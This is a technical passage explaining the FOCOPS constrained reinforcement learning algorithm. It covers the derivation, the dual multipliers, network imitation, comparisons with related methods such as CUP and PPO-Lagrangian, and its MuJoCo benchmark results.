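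The last factor is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities, and ζ must take the value that makes them add up to 1. (The proof by Zhang and colleagues has ζ/λ + 1 at this point, a sign slip that the scaling absorbs.) Writing the factor as 1/Z(s) gives Theorem 1 of the FOCOPS paper:

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum over a of π_k(a|s) exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ ).

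The exponential is always positive, so no probability can become negative. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

A short calculation confirms that this is the maximum. For any policy π, the quantity to maximise in state s equals

λ log Z(s) − λ D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse. The identity also justifies the imitation step because, for fixed multipliers, the network policy with the smallest average divergence D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) also has the highest Lagrangian among all policies the network can represent.

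Zhang and colleagues point out that CPO's worst-case bound on the cost also applies to π* whenever π_k is feasible. The bound does not necessarily hold for the network that imitates π*. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) claim a tighter bound for CUP, an algorithm that first improves the policy and then projects it back onto the safe region.

### The dual problem and its two multipliers

Substituting π* into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in only two unknowns, however many states there are:

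minimise λδ + νb̃ + λ E[ log Z(s) ] over λ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0.

Like the dual function of the whole CMDP, this one is convex, and its slopes have a simple meaning:

- The slope in ν is b̃ minus the expected cost advantage of π*. (The main text of the FOCOPS paper has the reward advantage here, but the proof in its appendix uses the cost advantage.)
- The slope in λ is δ minus the average divergence of π* from π_k.

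If π* exceeds the cost limit, the slope in ν is negative and the minimum lies at a larger ν. Similarly, if π* leaves the trust region, the minimum lies at a larger λ. At the minimum, both constraints hold, and a multiplier is positive only if its constraint binds.

The cost multiplier ν again converts cost into units of reward. As in CPO, solving the dual problem gives a new value of ν for each update.

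The temperature λ sets how strongly differences in the combined advantage A − νA_C affect the probabilities. If one action's combined advantage exceeds another's by λ, the update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, or about 2.7. As λ approaches zero, π* approaches a greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest combined advantage. As λ grows, π* approaches π_k, so at high λ the policy is only as exploratory as π_k, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as more exploratory. If the rewards are multiplied by a constant, λ and ν must be multiplied by the same constant to give the same π*.

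The formula divides by λ, so it is undefined when λ is zero, which happens when the trust region does not bind. The theorem's statement omits this case. It arises in the fast/slow example when the agent goes fast 45% of the time and δ is 0.02. The cost limit stops the update at 50%, where the divergence is only 0.005, and the dual minimum is at ν = 1 and λ = 0. The case should be rare in larger problems. Without the trust region, some best solution of the update problem would be deterministic in all but at most one state, and such a policy usually lies far from π_k. In practice, FOCOPS avoids the case by keeping λ at a fixed positive value and adjusting only ν.

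### An example with three actions

Suppose that in a single state the current policy picks each of three actions with probability 1/3. Their reward advantages are 2, 0 and −2, and their cost advantages are 3, −1 and −2. The first action has the highest reward and the highest cost, the second has average reward and slightly below-average cost, and the third has the lowest reward and the lowest cost. With λ = 1.5, π* depends on ν as follows.

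| ν | Probabilities of the three actions | Expected reward advantage | Expected cost advantage | Divergence from π_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.685 | 0.30, 0.49, 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.56, 0.29 | −0.28 | −0.70 | 0.13 |

For ν = 0.5, the combined advantages are 0.5 (from 2 − 0.5 × 3), 0.5 and −1. Dividing these by 1.5 and taking exponentials gives 1.40, 1.40 and 0.51. Scaling the results to sum to 1 gives the second row.

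At ν = 0, the update ignores cost and shifts most of the probability to the first action. At ν = 0.5, the first two actions tie, and compared with ν = 0, the expected reward advantage is 0.86 lower and the expected cost advantage is 1.41 lower. At ν = 1, the expected reward advantage is 1.68 lower than at ν = 0, and the new policy is expected to earn less reward than the current one. This makes sense only when the current policy is over the cost limit. Raising ν increases the second action's probability the most, because the third action, though safer, loses too much reward.

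With ν fixed at 1, raising λ makes the update smaller but does not change the ranking of the actions. The second action has probability 87% at λ = 0.5, 56% at λ = 1.5 and 40% at λ = 5, and the divergence is 0.66, 0.13 and 0.013 respectively.

All the divergences in the table are well above the 0.02 that a typical trust region allows, so λ = 1.5 is not the solution of the dual for δ = 0.02. If the current policy is exactly at the cost limit, solving the dual gives λ ≈ 2.70 and ν ≈ 0.70. The new probabilities are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.26, which raise the expected reward advantage by 0.108 without changing the expected cost. The dual function is also 0.108 at this point, as strong duality requires. Without the cost constraint, an update of the same size would raise the expected reward advantage by 0.33.

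CPO's formula ν = r/s gives almost the same value of ν. For a policy whose probabilities can be adjusted freely, r is the covariance of the reward and cost advantages, 3.33, and s is the variance of the cost advantages, 4.67. This gives ν = 0.71. The two values converge as δ shrinks, because CPO's linear and quadratic approximations become exact for small steps.

The update problem has no solution if the current policy is too far over the limit. With the same numbers and δ = 0.02, no policy in the trust region has an expected cost advantage below about −0.42, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a predicted drop of 42 in the cost return. According to the surrogate, one update can therefore bring a policy that exceeds the limit by 30 back to it, but not one that exceeds it by 50.

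### Earlier algorithms with the same exponential form

Multiplying the old policy by an exponential of the advantage was not new in 2020. Peters (2007) gave the title *Relative Entropy Policy Search* to a technical report, and Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) used it again for the conference paper that set out the method, known as REPS. When REPS updates a policy repeatedly, the new policy is proportional to

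π_k(a|s) exp( δ_V(s, a)/η ).

Here η is the temperature, and δ_V(s, a) is the Bellman error, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. REPS maximises the average reward per step, so this expression has no discount factor. If V were the current policy's value function for average rewards, the Bellman error would be the advantage plus a constant, which cancels in the scaling. REPS instead finds V by minimising a dual function, in which the values are the multipliers for the balance condition from the linear programme for small CMDPs.

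Because of the balance condition, REPS optimises over the states the new policy will visit as well as its actions, and limits the divergence of both together. It therefore does not need the surrogate's assumption that the states stay the same. But the joint problem is harder to solve at scale, and the 2010 experiments covered small test problems, a car that must climb a hill, and a simulated table tennis robot that learned to choose between ready-made strokes. Starting from a success rate of about 24%, the robot could get stuck at about 39%, but with a better starting policy it could reach about 59%. A plausible reason is that the REPS update, like the FOCOPS update, multiplies old probabilities, so an action that the old policy hardly ever takes stays rare for many updates even if it is good.

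In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) fixed the distribution of states and optimised only the actions in each. They derived the formula differently, by treating success as an observed event and asking which actions most likely led to it. Like statistical algorithms for such inference problems, their method, MPO, alternates between two steps: computing a target policy proportional to π_k exp(Q/η) and fitting a network to it. Using Q instead of A does not change the target, because V(s) is the same for all actions in a state and cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

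MPO also started with a fixed weight on the divergence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced it with a hard limit because the weight is difficult to choose when the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) likewise calls the temperature difficult to tune and finds it from the convex dual. MPO can do this because its learned Q function can score several actions in the same state without further interaction with the environment, and those scores give an estimate of Z(s). FOCOPS normally has only one recorded action per state, too few for a useful estimate. *V-MPO* (2019), which like FOCOPS uses advantages and fresh data, limits the divergence of the joint distribution over states and actions, so it needs only one scaling constant for the whole batch and can still adjust its temperature.

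FOCOPS builds directly on supervised policy update (SPU), an earlier method by the same three researchers for problems without costs. *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018) presents the two steps, solving for an unrestricted policy and then fitting a network to it, as a general technique that works with different measures of distance. With the same divergence as in FOCOPS, the SPU solution is π_k exp(A/λ)/Z. SPU also caps the divergence in every state and gives any state that would exceed the cap its own, higher temperature.

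The exponential depends on the order of the two policies in the divergence. When Vuong and colleagues constrained D_KL(π_k ‖ π) instead, the solution became

π_k(a|s) λ(s) / (λ′(s) − A(s, a)),

with two constants per state. This version is more lenient towards bad actions. In the three-action example without costs, if both versions give the first action 55%, the third keeps 18% under this formula and 16% under the exponential one.

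SPU scored 27% higher than TRPO on average over ten simulated robot tasks and 55% higher than PPO over 60 Atari games, so the two-step approach already had some experimental support before FOCOPS added costs to it. FOCOPS does this by replacing A with A − νA_C in the formula. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to apply these ideas to reinforcement learning with cost constraints. The exponential of A − νA_C also appears in NPG-PD, with η₁/(1 − γ) in place of 1/λ.

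### Several cost limits

With m costs, each has its own cost advantage, margin b̃ᵢ and multiplier νᵢ. The derivation goes through unchanged, and the optimal update policy becomes

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp( (A(s, a) − ν₁A_C₁(s, a) − … − ν_mA_C_m(s, a))/λ ).

With m cost constraints, the dual has m + 1 unknowns, and the term νb̃ becomes the sum of the νᵢb̃ᵢ. These constraints are all linear, so a feasible current policy still guarantees strong duality.

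The special treatment of linear constraints matters here because a policy at several limits at once may have no strictly feasible neighbour. Suppose a designer wants to keep a quantity at exactly its present average, and so imposes both an upper and a lower limit at that value. The second cost is then the negative of the first, so any update that lowers one raises the other. No policy satisfies both constraints strictly, but strong duality still holds.

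The multipliers are no longer unique in this case, since only the difference ν₁ − ν₂ affects the policy. In the three-action example with δ = 0.02, the pairs (0.70, 0) and (1.70, 1) give the same update. An algorithm that adjusts the multipliers gradually could raise both equally without changing the policy, so large multipliers do not always mean that the limits are hard to meet.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a related method that computes a separate exponential policy for each objective, with its own temperature, and combines these policies only when fitting the network. Each temperature controls how greedily the policy pursues its objective, but unlike the multipliers νᵢ, the temperatures do not hold any total under a fixed limit.

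## FOCOPS, step two: training a neural network policy

The formula for π* gives the ideal probability of each action, but an agent cannot easily act on it. With continuous actions, the agent would need to compute the normalising constant Z(s), an integral over all possible actions, in every state it meets. Each update also multiplies the previous policy by another exponential, so the agent would have to evaluate the advantages from every past update before each move. FOCOPS avoids both problems by training the policy network to imitate π* and then starting the next update from that network.

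### The imitation gradient

Zhang and colleagues look for the network parameters θ that minimise the average of D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) over the states that the old policy π_k visited. In a single state, this divergence is the sum over actions of π_θ(a|s) log( π_θ(a|s)/π*(a|s) ). Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives

log π*(a|s) = log π_k(a|s) + (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ − log Z(s).

Inserting this into the divergence gives

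D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_k) − (1/λ) × sum over a of π_θ(a|s)(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) + log Z(s).

Z(s) depends on the old policy, its advantages and the two multipliers, but not on θ. Its gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero, so training never has to compute Z(s).

The sum in the middle runs over all actions, while the data contain only the actions that the old policy took. As in CPO's surrogate, weighting each recorded action by the ratio π_θ/π_k corrects for this. The gradient in state s is then

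∇D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = ∇D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_k) − (1/λ) E[ (∇π_θ(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) ],

where E averages over actions from π_k. Everything in this expression is available from recorded data and the two networks, old and new.

The order of the two policies in the divergence determines whether the constant Z(s) drops out. If FOCOPS minimised D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ) instead, it would have to weight each recorded action by π*/π_k, which contains 1/Z(s).

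In the three-action example with ν = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the combined advantages are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. At the start of the update, the network still equals the old policy, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient. The first step therefore shifts probability from the third action to the other two. As the policy moves away from the old one, the divergence term opposes this shift more strongly. Its gradient cancels the gradient from the advantages at π*, where the probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16%.

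This balance point is exactly π* only if the network can produce any set of probabilities. The networks in the original experiments output a bell curve for each motor, with a centre that depends on the state and a width that is the same in all states. If the ideal policy π* has two peaks, or is narrow in one state and wide in another, these networks can only approximate it.

### The training loop

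One iteration of FOCOPS goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of steps, and keep a copy of the policy as π_k.
2. Average the discounted cost of the episodes in the batch to estimate the cost return J_C.
3. Estimate the reward and cost advantages of every recorded action.
4. Change the cost multiplier once, setting ν to ν + α(J_C − b) and cutting it off at 0 and at a maximum ν_max.
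5. Split the batch into minibatches. For each one, take a gradient step on the reward value network, one on the cost value network and one on the policy. States in which the policy has already moved further than δ from π_k do not count towards the policy step.
6. Go through the batch up to ten times, but stop early if the average divergence from π_k over the whole batch exceeds δ.

Step 3 uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning. The value network predicts a return for each state. The error at step t is the reward received plus γ times the next state's predicted value, minus the current state's predicted value. GAE estimates the advantage by adding this error to all later ones, weighting the error l steps later by (γβ)ˡ. With β = 0, the estimate depends on the value network for everything after the first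 reward, so the network's mistakes bias it. Raising β to 1 removes that bias by using all the recorded rewards, but adds noise. FOCOPS uses β = 0.95, so with γ = 0.99 an error 20 steps later still has a weight of 0.29. FOCOPS estimates the cost advantage the same way, using costs and the cost value network.

Zhang and colleagues used slightly different settings for their two groups of tasks, in which robots either walk under a speed limit or move around a circle without leaving a safe zone.

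| Setting | Speed-limit tasks | Circle tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature λ | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Trust region δ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Starting value of ν | 0 | 0 |
| Step size α for ν | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maximum ν_max | 2 | 2 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Steps per batch | 2,048 | 50,000 |
| Steps per minibatch | 64 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate of the networks | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Each network has two hidden layers of 64 units. Their learning rates fall linearly to zero during training, while the step size for ν stays constant. In the speed-limit tasks, one batch allows at most 320 policy steps (ten passes over 32 minibatches). Later users have changed some of these values. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, ran FOCOPS with 20,000 steps per batch and a starting ν of 1.

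An episode can last 1,000 steps, so a batch of 2,048 may hold only two complete episodes. The estimate of J_C used to update ν can therefore be very noisy in the speed-limit tasks. A small step size averages out some of this noise but also makes ν slower to respond.

The pseudocode in the FOCOPS paper contains a slip. The training target for the cost value network should be its current prediction plus the *cost* advantage, but the pseudocode adds the reward advantage. A programmer who copied it literally would train the cost network on a mixture of reward and cost. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* has a similar slip, using the reward instead of the cost in the error for cost GAE. Zhang and colleagues published their FOCOPS code, so programmers can check the printed formulas against it.

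### A fixed temperature

Solving the dual problem for each batch would require computing Z(s), which is impractical for robots with many motors. Zhang and colleagues instead try several values of λ, choose one, and keep it fixed for the whole run. They point out that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random, has a similar temperature parameter that works reasonably well when fixed.

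With a fixed λ, π* is no longer guaranteed to lie inside the trust region. In the three-action example, the π* for λ = 1.5 and ν = 0.5 has a divergence of 0.08 from the old policy, four times the limit of 0.02. The early stop ends the update when the policy has reached about 38%, 38% and 24%, well before it matches π*. Any λ below about 3.3 would give the same stopping point in this example, because a lower λ moves the target further along the same path.

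A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that δ partly serves as an adaptive λ and may hide the effect of different fixed values of λ. The reviewer asked for tests that vary δ as well. The published sensitivity tests vary λ and ν_max but not δ, so the low sensitivity to λ that they report may be partly due to the early stop.

There is another reason why one λ can serve several robots. Zhang and colleagues subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide them by their standard deviation before each policy update. If they treat reward and cost separately, with standard deviations σ and σ_C, the exponent in π* becomes (apart from constants that cancel)

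(A/σ − νA_C/σ_C)/λ = (A − ν(σ/σ_C)A_C)/(λσ).

The temperature in the original units is thus λσ, and the cost multiplier is νσ/σ_C. For example, with σ = 10 and σ_C = 2, the nominal λ = 1.5 acts as a temperature of 15, and ν = 1 acts as a multiplier of 5. Both adapt when rewards or costs change scale. A maximum ν of 2 can therefore be enough for tasks with very different rewards, because it gives cost up to twice the weight of reward once both are on a common scale.

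The per-state filter in step 5 further limits the policy's movement. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that their approximations hold only near the old policy. Training moves the policy away from π_k to bring it closer to π*, so being far from π_k at some state does not imply being far from π*. Another reviewer, puzzled by the filter, argued that it did and that such states therefore need more training. The filter does have an odd side effect, which is that it removes the state's whole gradient, including the divergence term that would pull the policy back. Once the policy at a state has crossed the threshold, only training on other states can change it there, in either direction, through the weights they share. In theory, FOCOPS's predecessor SPU handled such states more gently, by giving them a higher temperature.

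### A multiplier that does not look ahead

The slope of the dual problem with respect to ν is the per-step margin b̃ minus the expected cost advantage of π*. Actions can't be sampled from π*, so Zhang and colleagues set the second term to zero, reasoning that π* is close to π_k and that π_k's own advantages average to zero. The paper's formula for the slope misprints the cost advantage as the reward advantage, but this doesn't affect the algorithm because both average to zero under π_k. Absorbing the factor 1 − γ in b̃ into the step size then gives the rule in step 4 of the training loop, which is the ordinary multiplier rule of PPO-L with a cap.

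FOCOPS drops the term for the predicted change in cost from the update of ν, which amounts to assuming that the policy update leaves cost unchanged. This can be a poor assumption even for a small update. Suppose the policy in the three-action example is exactly at the limit and ν is 0. The best update for reward with a divergence of 0.02 has an expected cost advantage of about 0.42, which predicts a rise of 42 in the cost return when γ = 0.99. The exact dual rule would raise ν before the policy moved, but the simplified rule leaves ν at 0 until the higher cost appears in the next batch.

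FOCOPS therefore gives up CPO's main advantage over Lagrangian methods, a multiplier that accounts for the effect of the coming update. Its multiplier ν instead accumulates past violations, so it can lag as it does in Lagrangian methods. It also stays at zero while the cost is below the limit, so the agent approaches the limit with no penalty.

ν can also respond slowly. The cost limit for the four-legged Ant robot was 103.12. If its cost return stays at 110, ν rises by 0.01 × 6.88 = 0.069 per batch. At that rate, ν takes 15 batches, or about 31,000 steps, to rise from 0 to 1. A run of a million steps has 488 batches. The two-legged Humanoid robot had a limit of 20.14. If it exceeded this limit by the same 6.7%, ν would rise by only 0.013 per batch and take 75 batches to reach 1. Dividing the excess by the limit would remove this difference, but the original rule uses the undivided excess.

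Fixing the temperature and dropping the predicted change make FOCOPS much simpler. A third reviewer considered these simplifications the paper's creative contribution, since the formula for π* follows easily from duality and the hard part is using it, but warned that they might not work in other applications.

### How FOCOPS differs from PPO-Lagrangian

With X = A − νA_C as the combined advantage and r as the ratio π_θ/π_k, the FOCOPS loss is equivalent to maximising the average of

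rX/λ − D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_k).

PPO-L, in its usual form, maximises PPO's clipped objective with X in place of A.

At the start of an update, when r = 1, the two gradients point in the same direction. The algorithms differ only in how they restrain the policy afterwards. PPO-L stops using a sample once its ratio has moved far enough in the favourable direction, while FOCOPS applies a penalty that grows steadily with the distance from the old policy.

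In the three-action example, PPO-L with ε = 0.2 can raise the probabilities of the first two actions to 40% each, leaving 20% for the third. If all the advantages were ten times smaller, PPO-L would eventually reach the same probabilities, because the clipping depends only on the ratio, but the FOCOPS target would be 34%, 34% and 31%. So FOCOPS makes large changes only where the estimated advantages are large, which seems sensible when small advantages are mostly noise. Rescaling the advantages within a batch cancels their overall size, but differences between states remain.

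A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper noted the similarity between its reward and cost terms and those of the Lagrangian baselines, apart from the KL constraint, and found it unclear how the baselines computed the gradient of the cost. The published appendix gives a PPO-L objective that clips only the reward part and adds the term ν(J_C − b). The plus sign must be a misprint, because it would reward the policy for incurring cost, and the descent step on ν would lower the multiplier whenever the cost exceeded the limit. The main text subtracts the term, and PPO-L stayed close to most of its cost limits in the experiments, which would be hard to explain if the code had used the printed sign. The TRPO-L objective in the appendix has the same error.

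In the speed-limit experiments, PPO-L and FOCOPS used the same network sizes, batch size, number of passes, learning rates and step size for ν. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cap on ν separately for each method, choosing 1 for PPO-L and 2 for FOCOPS. A difference in results is therefore mostly evidence about clipping and KL penalties, rather than about the multiplier rule, which both methods share.

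### What remains of the guarantee

CPO's worst-case bound covers π* but not necessarily the network that imitates it. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the trust region and has a predicted cost of at most b. The early stop keeps the network's divergence near δ, though it can end slightly above δ because training stops only after crossing the threshold. But FOCOPS does not ensure that the network's predicted cost is at most b, because it lacks the cost test that CPO runs in its line search before accepting a step.

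A small example shows how imitation alone can break the cost limit, even with exact multipliers. An agent spends half its time in a harmless state and half in a risky one. In both states it goes fast or slow with equal probability, and its cost return is exactly at the limit. The reward advantage is +1 for fast and −1 for slow in both states. The cost advantages are the same in the risky state but zero in the harmless one. For δ = 0.02, solving the dual gives ν = 1 and λ ≈ 3.5. The optimal update policy goes fast 64% of the time in the harmless state and stays at 50% in the risky state, so its predicted cost is unchanged.

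Suppose the network cannot distinguish the two states. The closest it can get to π* is to go fast about 57% of the time in both. At γ = 0.99, this raises the predicted cost return to about 7 above the limit. In later batches, ν would rise from 1 towards 2, the correct multiplier for this cruder network, and the policy would return to the limit. No bound for π* rules out this temporary violation.

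A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper raised this problem, asking whether FOCOPS might be less safe than CPO or PCPO in some environments and how the resulting policy relates to the true solution of the update problem for networks. Another reviewer asked for a discussion and an experimental test of how simplifications such as the per-state filter affect the guarantees. After the authors replied, the first reviewer wrote that the concerns had been addressed. However, the published paper states the bound only for π* and includes no experiment without the filter. The abstract's claim of an approximate upper bound "throughout training" is too strong for the networks that control the robots.

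The FOCOPS derivation assumes that the current policy is feasible, but some robots began training above their cost limit. In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that ν rises for as long as the limit is exceeded, so the policy should become feasible after some iterations. They report that this happened with the Swimmer robot and in one of the circle tasks. The argument is plausible, but it is the usual one for Lagrangian methods and does not bound how long recovery takes. Unlike CPO, FOCOPS has no separate recovery step, so it keeps optimising for reward while the policy is infeasible, with a penalty that may still be too weak.

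The paper lists the cost limits beside the results, as several reviewers wanted. In response to one reviewer's objection to the use of a single limit, an appendix tests limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of an unconstrained agent's cost. The paper does not include the requested experiments with several cost limits at once.

### CUP: projecting onto the cost limit

"Projection" has two meanings in this literature. FOCOPS projects π* onto the policies that a network can represent, while PCPO and CUP project a reward-seeking policy onto those that meet the cost limit. CUP is essentially a first-order version of PCPO, and *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* describes its two steps:

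1. Improve the policy for reward alone with PPO's clipped objective. Call the result π_half.
2. Starting from the old parameters, minimise D_KL(π_half ‖ π_θ) plus ν times the predicted cost of π_θ.

The second step trains the new policy to stay close to the reward-seeking policy while keeping the cost low, and ν sets the balance between the two. CUP computes the predicted cost directly from GAE advantages, which already add up errors over many later steps. To avoid counting those errors twice, CUP multiplies the average advantage by (1 − γβ)/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.95, this factor is about 6 instead of 100.

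In theory, step 2 also adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, equal to a coefficient κ times the square root of the divergence from the old policy. In practice, CUP updates ν by the same rule as FOCOPS. Its designers also argue that the new policy is close to the old one, so they set the expected cost advantage to about zero. CUP's projection therefore enforces the limit only as well as the current ν does, and the new policy may still exceed it.

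Unlike the bound for π*, the theoretical bound for CUP covers a network policy, but it is of little use for robots. For any positive β, it contains a factor that grows with the number of states, so it is infinite in a continuous state space. The bound is also proportional to κ, which implies that removing the safety margin guarantees zero violation. This cannot be true in general, because without the margin CUP relies on the plain surrogate, which can underestimate the true cost, as it did for the two-state robot.

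### Does projection change the optimum?

Belouadah and colleagues write that projections like those in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce feasibility and "do not preserve equivalence with the original constrained optimum", which can hurt performance. They give no proof, but cite an earlier evaluation of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

One way to test the claim is to ask where each algorithm would come to rest if its gradients were exact. When the FOCOPS network equals the old policy, the divergence term has no gradient, and the rest is

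∇L(θ) = −((1 − γ)/λ) (∇J − ν∇J_C).

So the policy stops changing only where ∇J = ν∇J_C. The multiplier stops changing only if J_C equals b, or if ν is 0 and J_C is below b. Together these are the first-order optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, of the original constrained problem for the network. The resting points of FOCOPS are therefore the same as the KKT points of that problem. Belouadah and colleagues prove equivalence in this sense for their own algorithm, CSPO.

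FOCOPS can still converge with the cost over the limit if the necessary multiplier is above ν_max. Biased advantage estimates also shift the point it converges to, as they would for any algorithm of this kind, and a KKT point may be only a local optimum. The calculation also doesn't show that training converges. In the example with the two indistinguishable states, a single update missed the constrained optimum, but the error disappears once ν has adapted. The criticism therefore applies to individual FOCOPS updates but not to the point where the algorithm would converge.

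CUP, by contrast, can stop at a policy that is not a constrained optimum. Let g and g_C be the gradients of reward and cost, and H the Fisher information matrix. If step 1 is a small gradient step ηg, the divergence in step 2 has a gradient of about −ηHg at the old parameters. The policy therefore stops changing when ηHg = νg_C, whereas a constrained optimum requires g itself to be a multiple of g_C.

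Suppose a network has two parameters, with g = (1, 1), g_C = (4, 1) and a diagonal H with entries 4 and 1. Then Hg = (4, 1), which equals g_C, so with ν = η the second step undoes the first. Yet moving the parameters in the direction (−1, 4) would raise the reward without changing the cost, to first order. So CUP can get stuck at a point that is not a local optimum. This happens because step 1 measures distance between parameters and step 2 measures distance between policies. If step 1 used the natural gradient H⁻¹g, the matrices would cancel and the optimum would be preserved, as in the KL version of PCPO.

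The criticism by Belouadah and colleagues is therefore somewhat valid for CUP as its paper describes it. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the calculation covers only a single small step, while real training takes many clipped steps per batch.

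## What the original FOCOPS experiments found

The original evidence for FOCOPS comes from eight simulated robot tasks. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) first reported results in a preprint, *First Order Optimization in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and changed many of the numbers for the NeurIPS conference version. The figures below come from the conference version unless the text names the preprint.

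### Speed limits and circles

In six of the tasks, a robot has to move forward without going too fast on average. The robots are standard models in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ant has four legs, Humanoid has two, and Swimmer is a chain of links. The other three, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, can move only in a vertical plane. The reward is the usual one for each robot, and the cost of a step is the robot's speed: |v_x| for robots that move along a line and √(v_x² + v_y²) for those that move on a surface. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO agent without constraints for a million steps and set the limit at half of its cost.

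The other two tasks, Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle, come from the CPO paper. The robot earns reward for running anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10, according to the formula

R = (x v_y − y v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − 10|),

and it pays a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip around the line x = 0. The strip extends 3 units to each side for Ant and 2.5 for Humanoid. A robot that runs along the circle at speed 1 earns 10 per step. If it stays inside the strip and runs along the edge at x = 3, it earns only 3/8 per step at the midpoint, where it is 7 units from the circle. The cost limit is 50, and training lasts ten million steps.

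Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with PPO-L, TRPO-L and CPO, running each method with ten random seeds. A NeurIPS reviewer regretted that they had not also compared it with PCPO.

### What the cost figures measure

The FOCOPS pseudocode discounts the cost of each episode, and the published results confirm that the reported costs are discounted too. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS had a return of 1,612 and a cost of 152. The reward is the forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot's average speed must have been at least 1.6. Since the cost at each step is the robot's speed, the undiscounted cost would be at least 1,612. With γ = 0.99, a steady speed of 1.6 would give a discounted cost of about 160. The reported figure is slightly lower because the robot starts from rest and the early steps count most.

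The circle costs also look discounted. About 80% of the circle lies outside the strip, so an unconstrained agent that ran laps for 1,000 steps would have an undiscounted cost of around 800, and a cost of 50 would be 6% of that. In the preprint's tests, the constrained agents' costs were 24% to 36% of the unconstrained agent's, which fits a discounted total of about 160 much better. With γ = 0.995, a limit of 50 lets the robot spend a quarter of its discounted time outside the strip.

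Discounting matters most for the speed limits, because the cost is discounted but the returns in the same tables are not. The first 300 steps of an episode carry 95% of the weight in the cost, while the return counts all 1,000 steps equally. On Walker2d, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. FOCOPS had a return of 2,486, of which at most 1,000 can come from staying upright, so the average speed over the episode was at least 1.49. The discounted cost of 81 corresponds to a weighted average speed of 0.81. The walker evidently sped up during the episode and spent most of it moving much faster than its nominal limit of 0.82. It did not necessarily learn to exploit the discounting, since any robot that starts from rest takes a while to reach full speed. But the limit restricts speed less than it appears to.

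### Returns and costs after training

The table gives the mean return over the ten seeds with its 95% confidence interval, followed by the mean cost in brackets. All values come from the last 100 episodes of training.

| Task | Limit | PPO-L | TRPO-L | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1291 ± 216 (98.8) | 1586 ± 78 (107.8) | 1406 ± 47 (100.3) | 1830 ± 23 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1141 ± 192 (151.5) | 1622 ± 39 (164.9) | 1471 ± 40 (150.1) | 1612 ± 26 (152.4) |
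| Hopper | 82.8 | 1434 ± 313 (81.3) | 750 ± 355 (87.6) | 1167 ± 258 (80.4) | 1953 ± 127 (81.8) |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 471 ± 49 (18.9) | 4062 ± 113 (19.2) | 3953 ± 174 (15.8) | 4530 ± 86 (18.6) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 29.7 ± 3.1 (24.7) | 21.2 ± 9.6 (28.6) | 20.3 ± 6.0 (23.9) | 31.9 ± 2.6 (25.3) |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 2074 ± 156 (81.7) | 1153 ± 473 (80.8) | 1040 ± 303 (78.1) | 2486 ± 158 (81.3) |
| Ant-Circle | 50.0 | 637 ± 88 (50.4) | 417 ± 42 (50.4) | 391 ± 44 (50.0) | 966 ± 46 (49.9) |
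| Humanoid-Circle | 50.0 | 1025 ± 23 (50.3) | 698 ± 14 (49.6) | 671 ± 13 (47.9) | 1106 ± 32 (49.9) |

FOCOPS has the highest mean return on five of the six speed tasks and on both circle tasks. Its interval lies above those of the other three methods on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and the two circle tasks. On Swimmer, its interval overlaps those of PPO-L and TRPO-L.

On HalfCheetah, TRPO-L's return is nine points higher than that of FOCOPS, well within the margin of error, but its cost exceeds the limit by 8.5%. Return on this task rises almost in proportion to speed, so TRPO-L would have a return of about 1,500 if scaled down to a cost of 152. FOCOPS therefore probably does better at equal cost.

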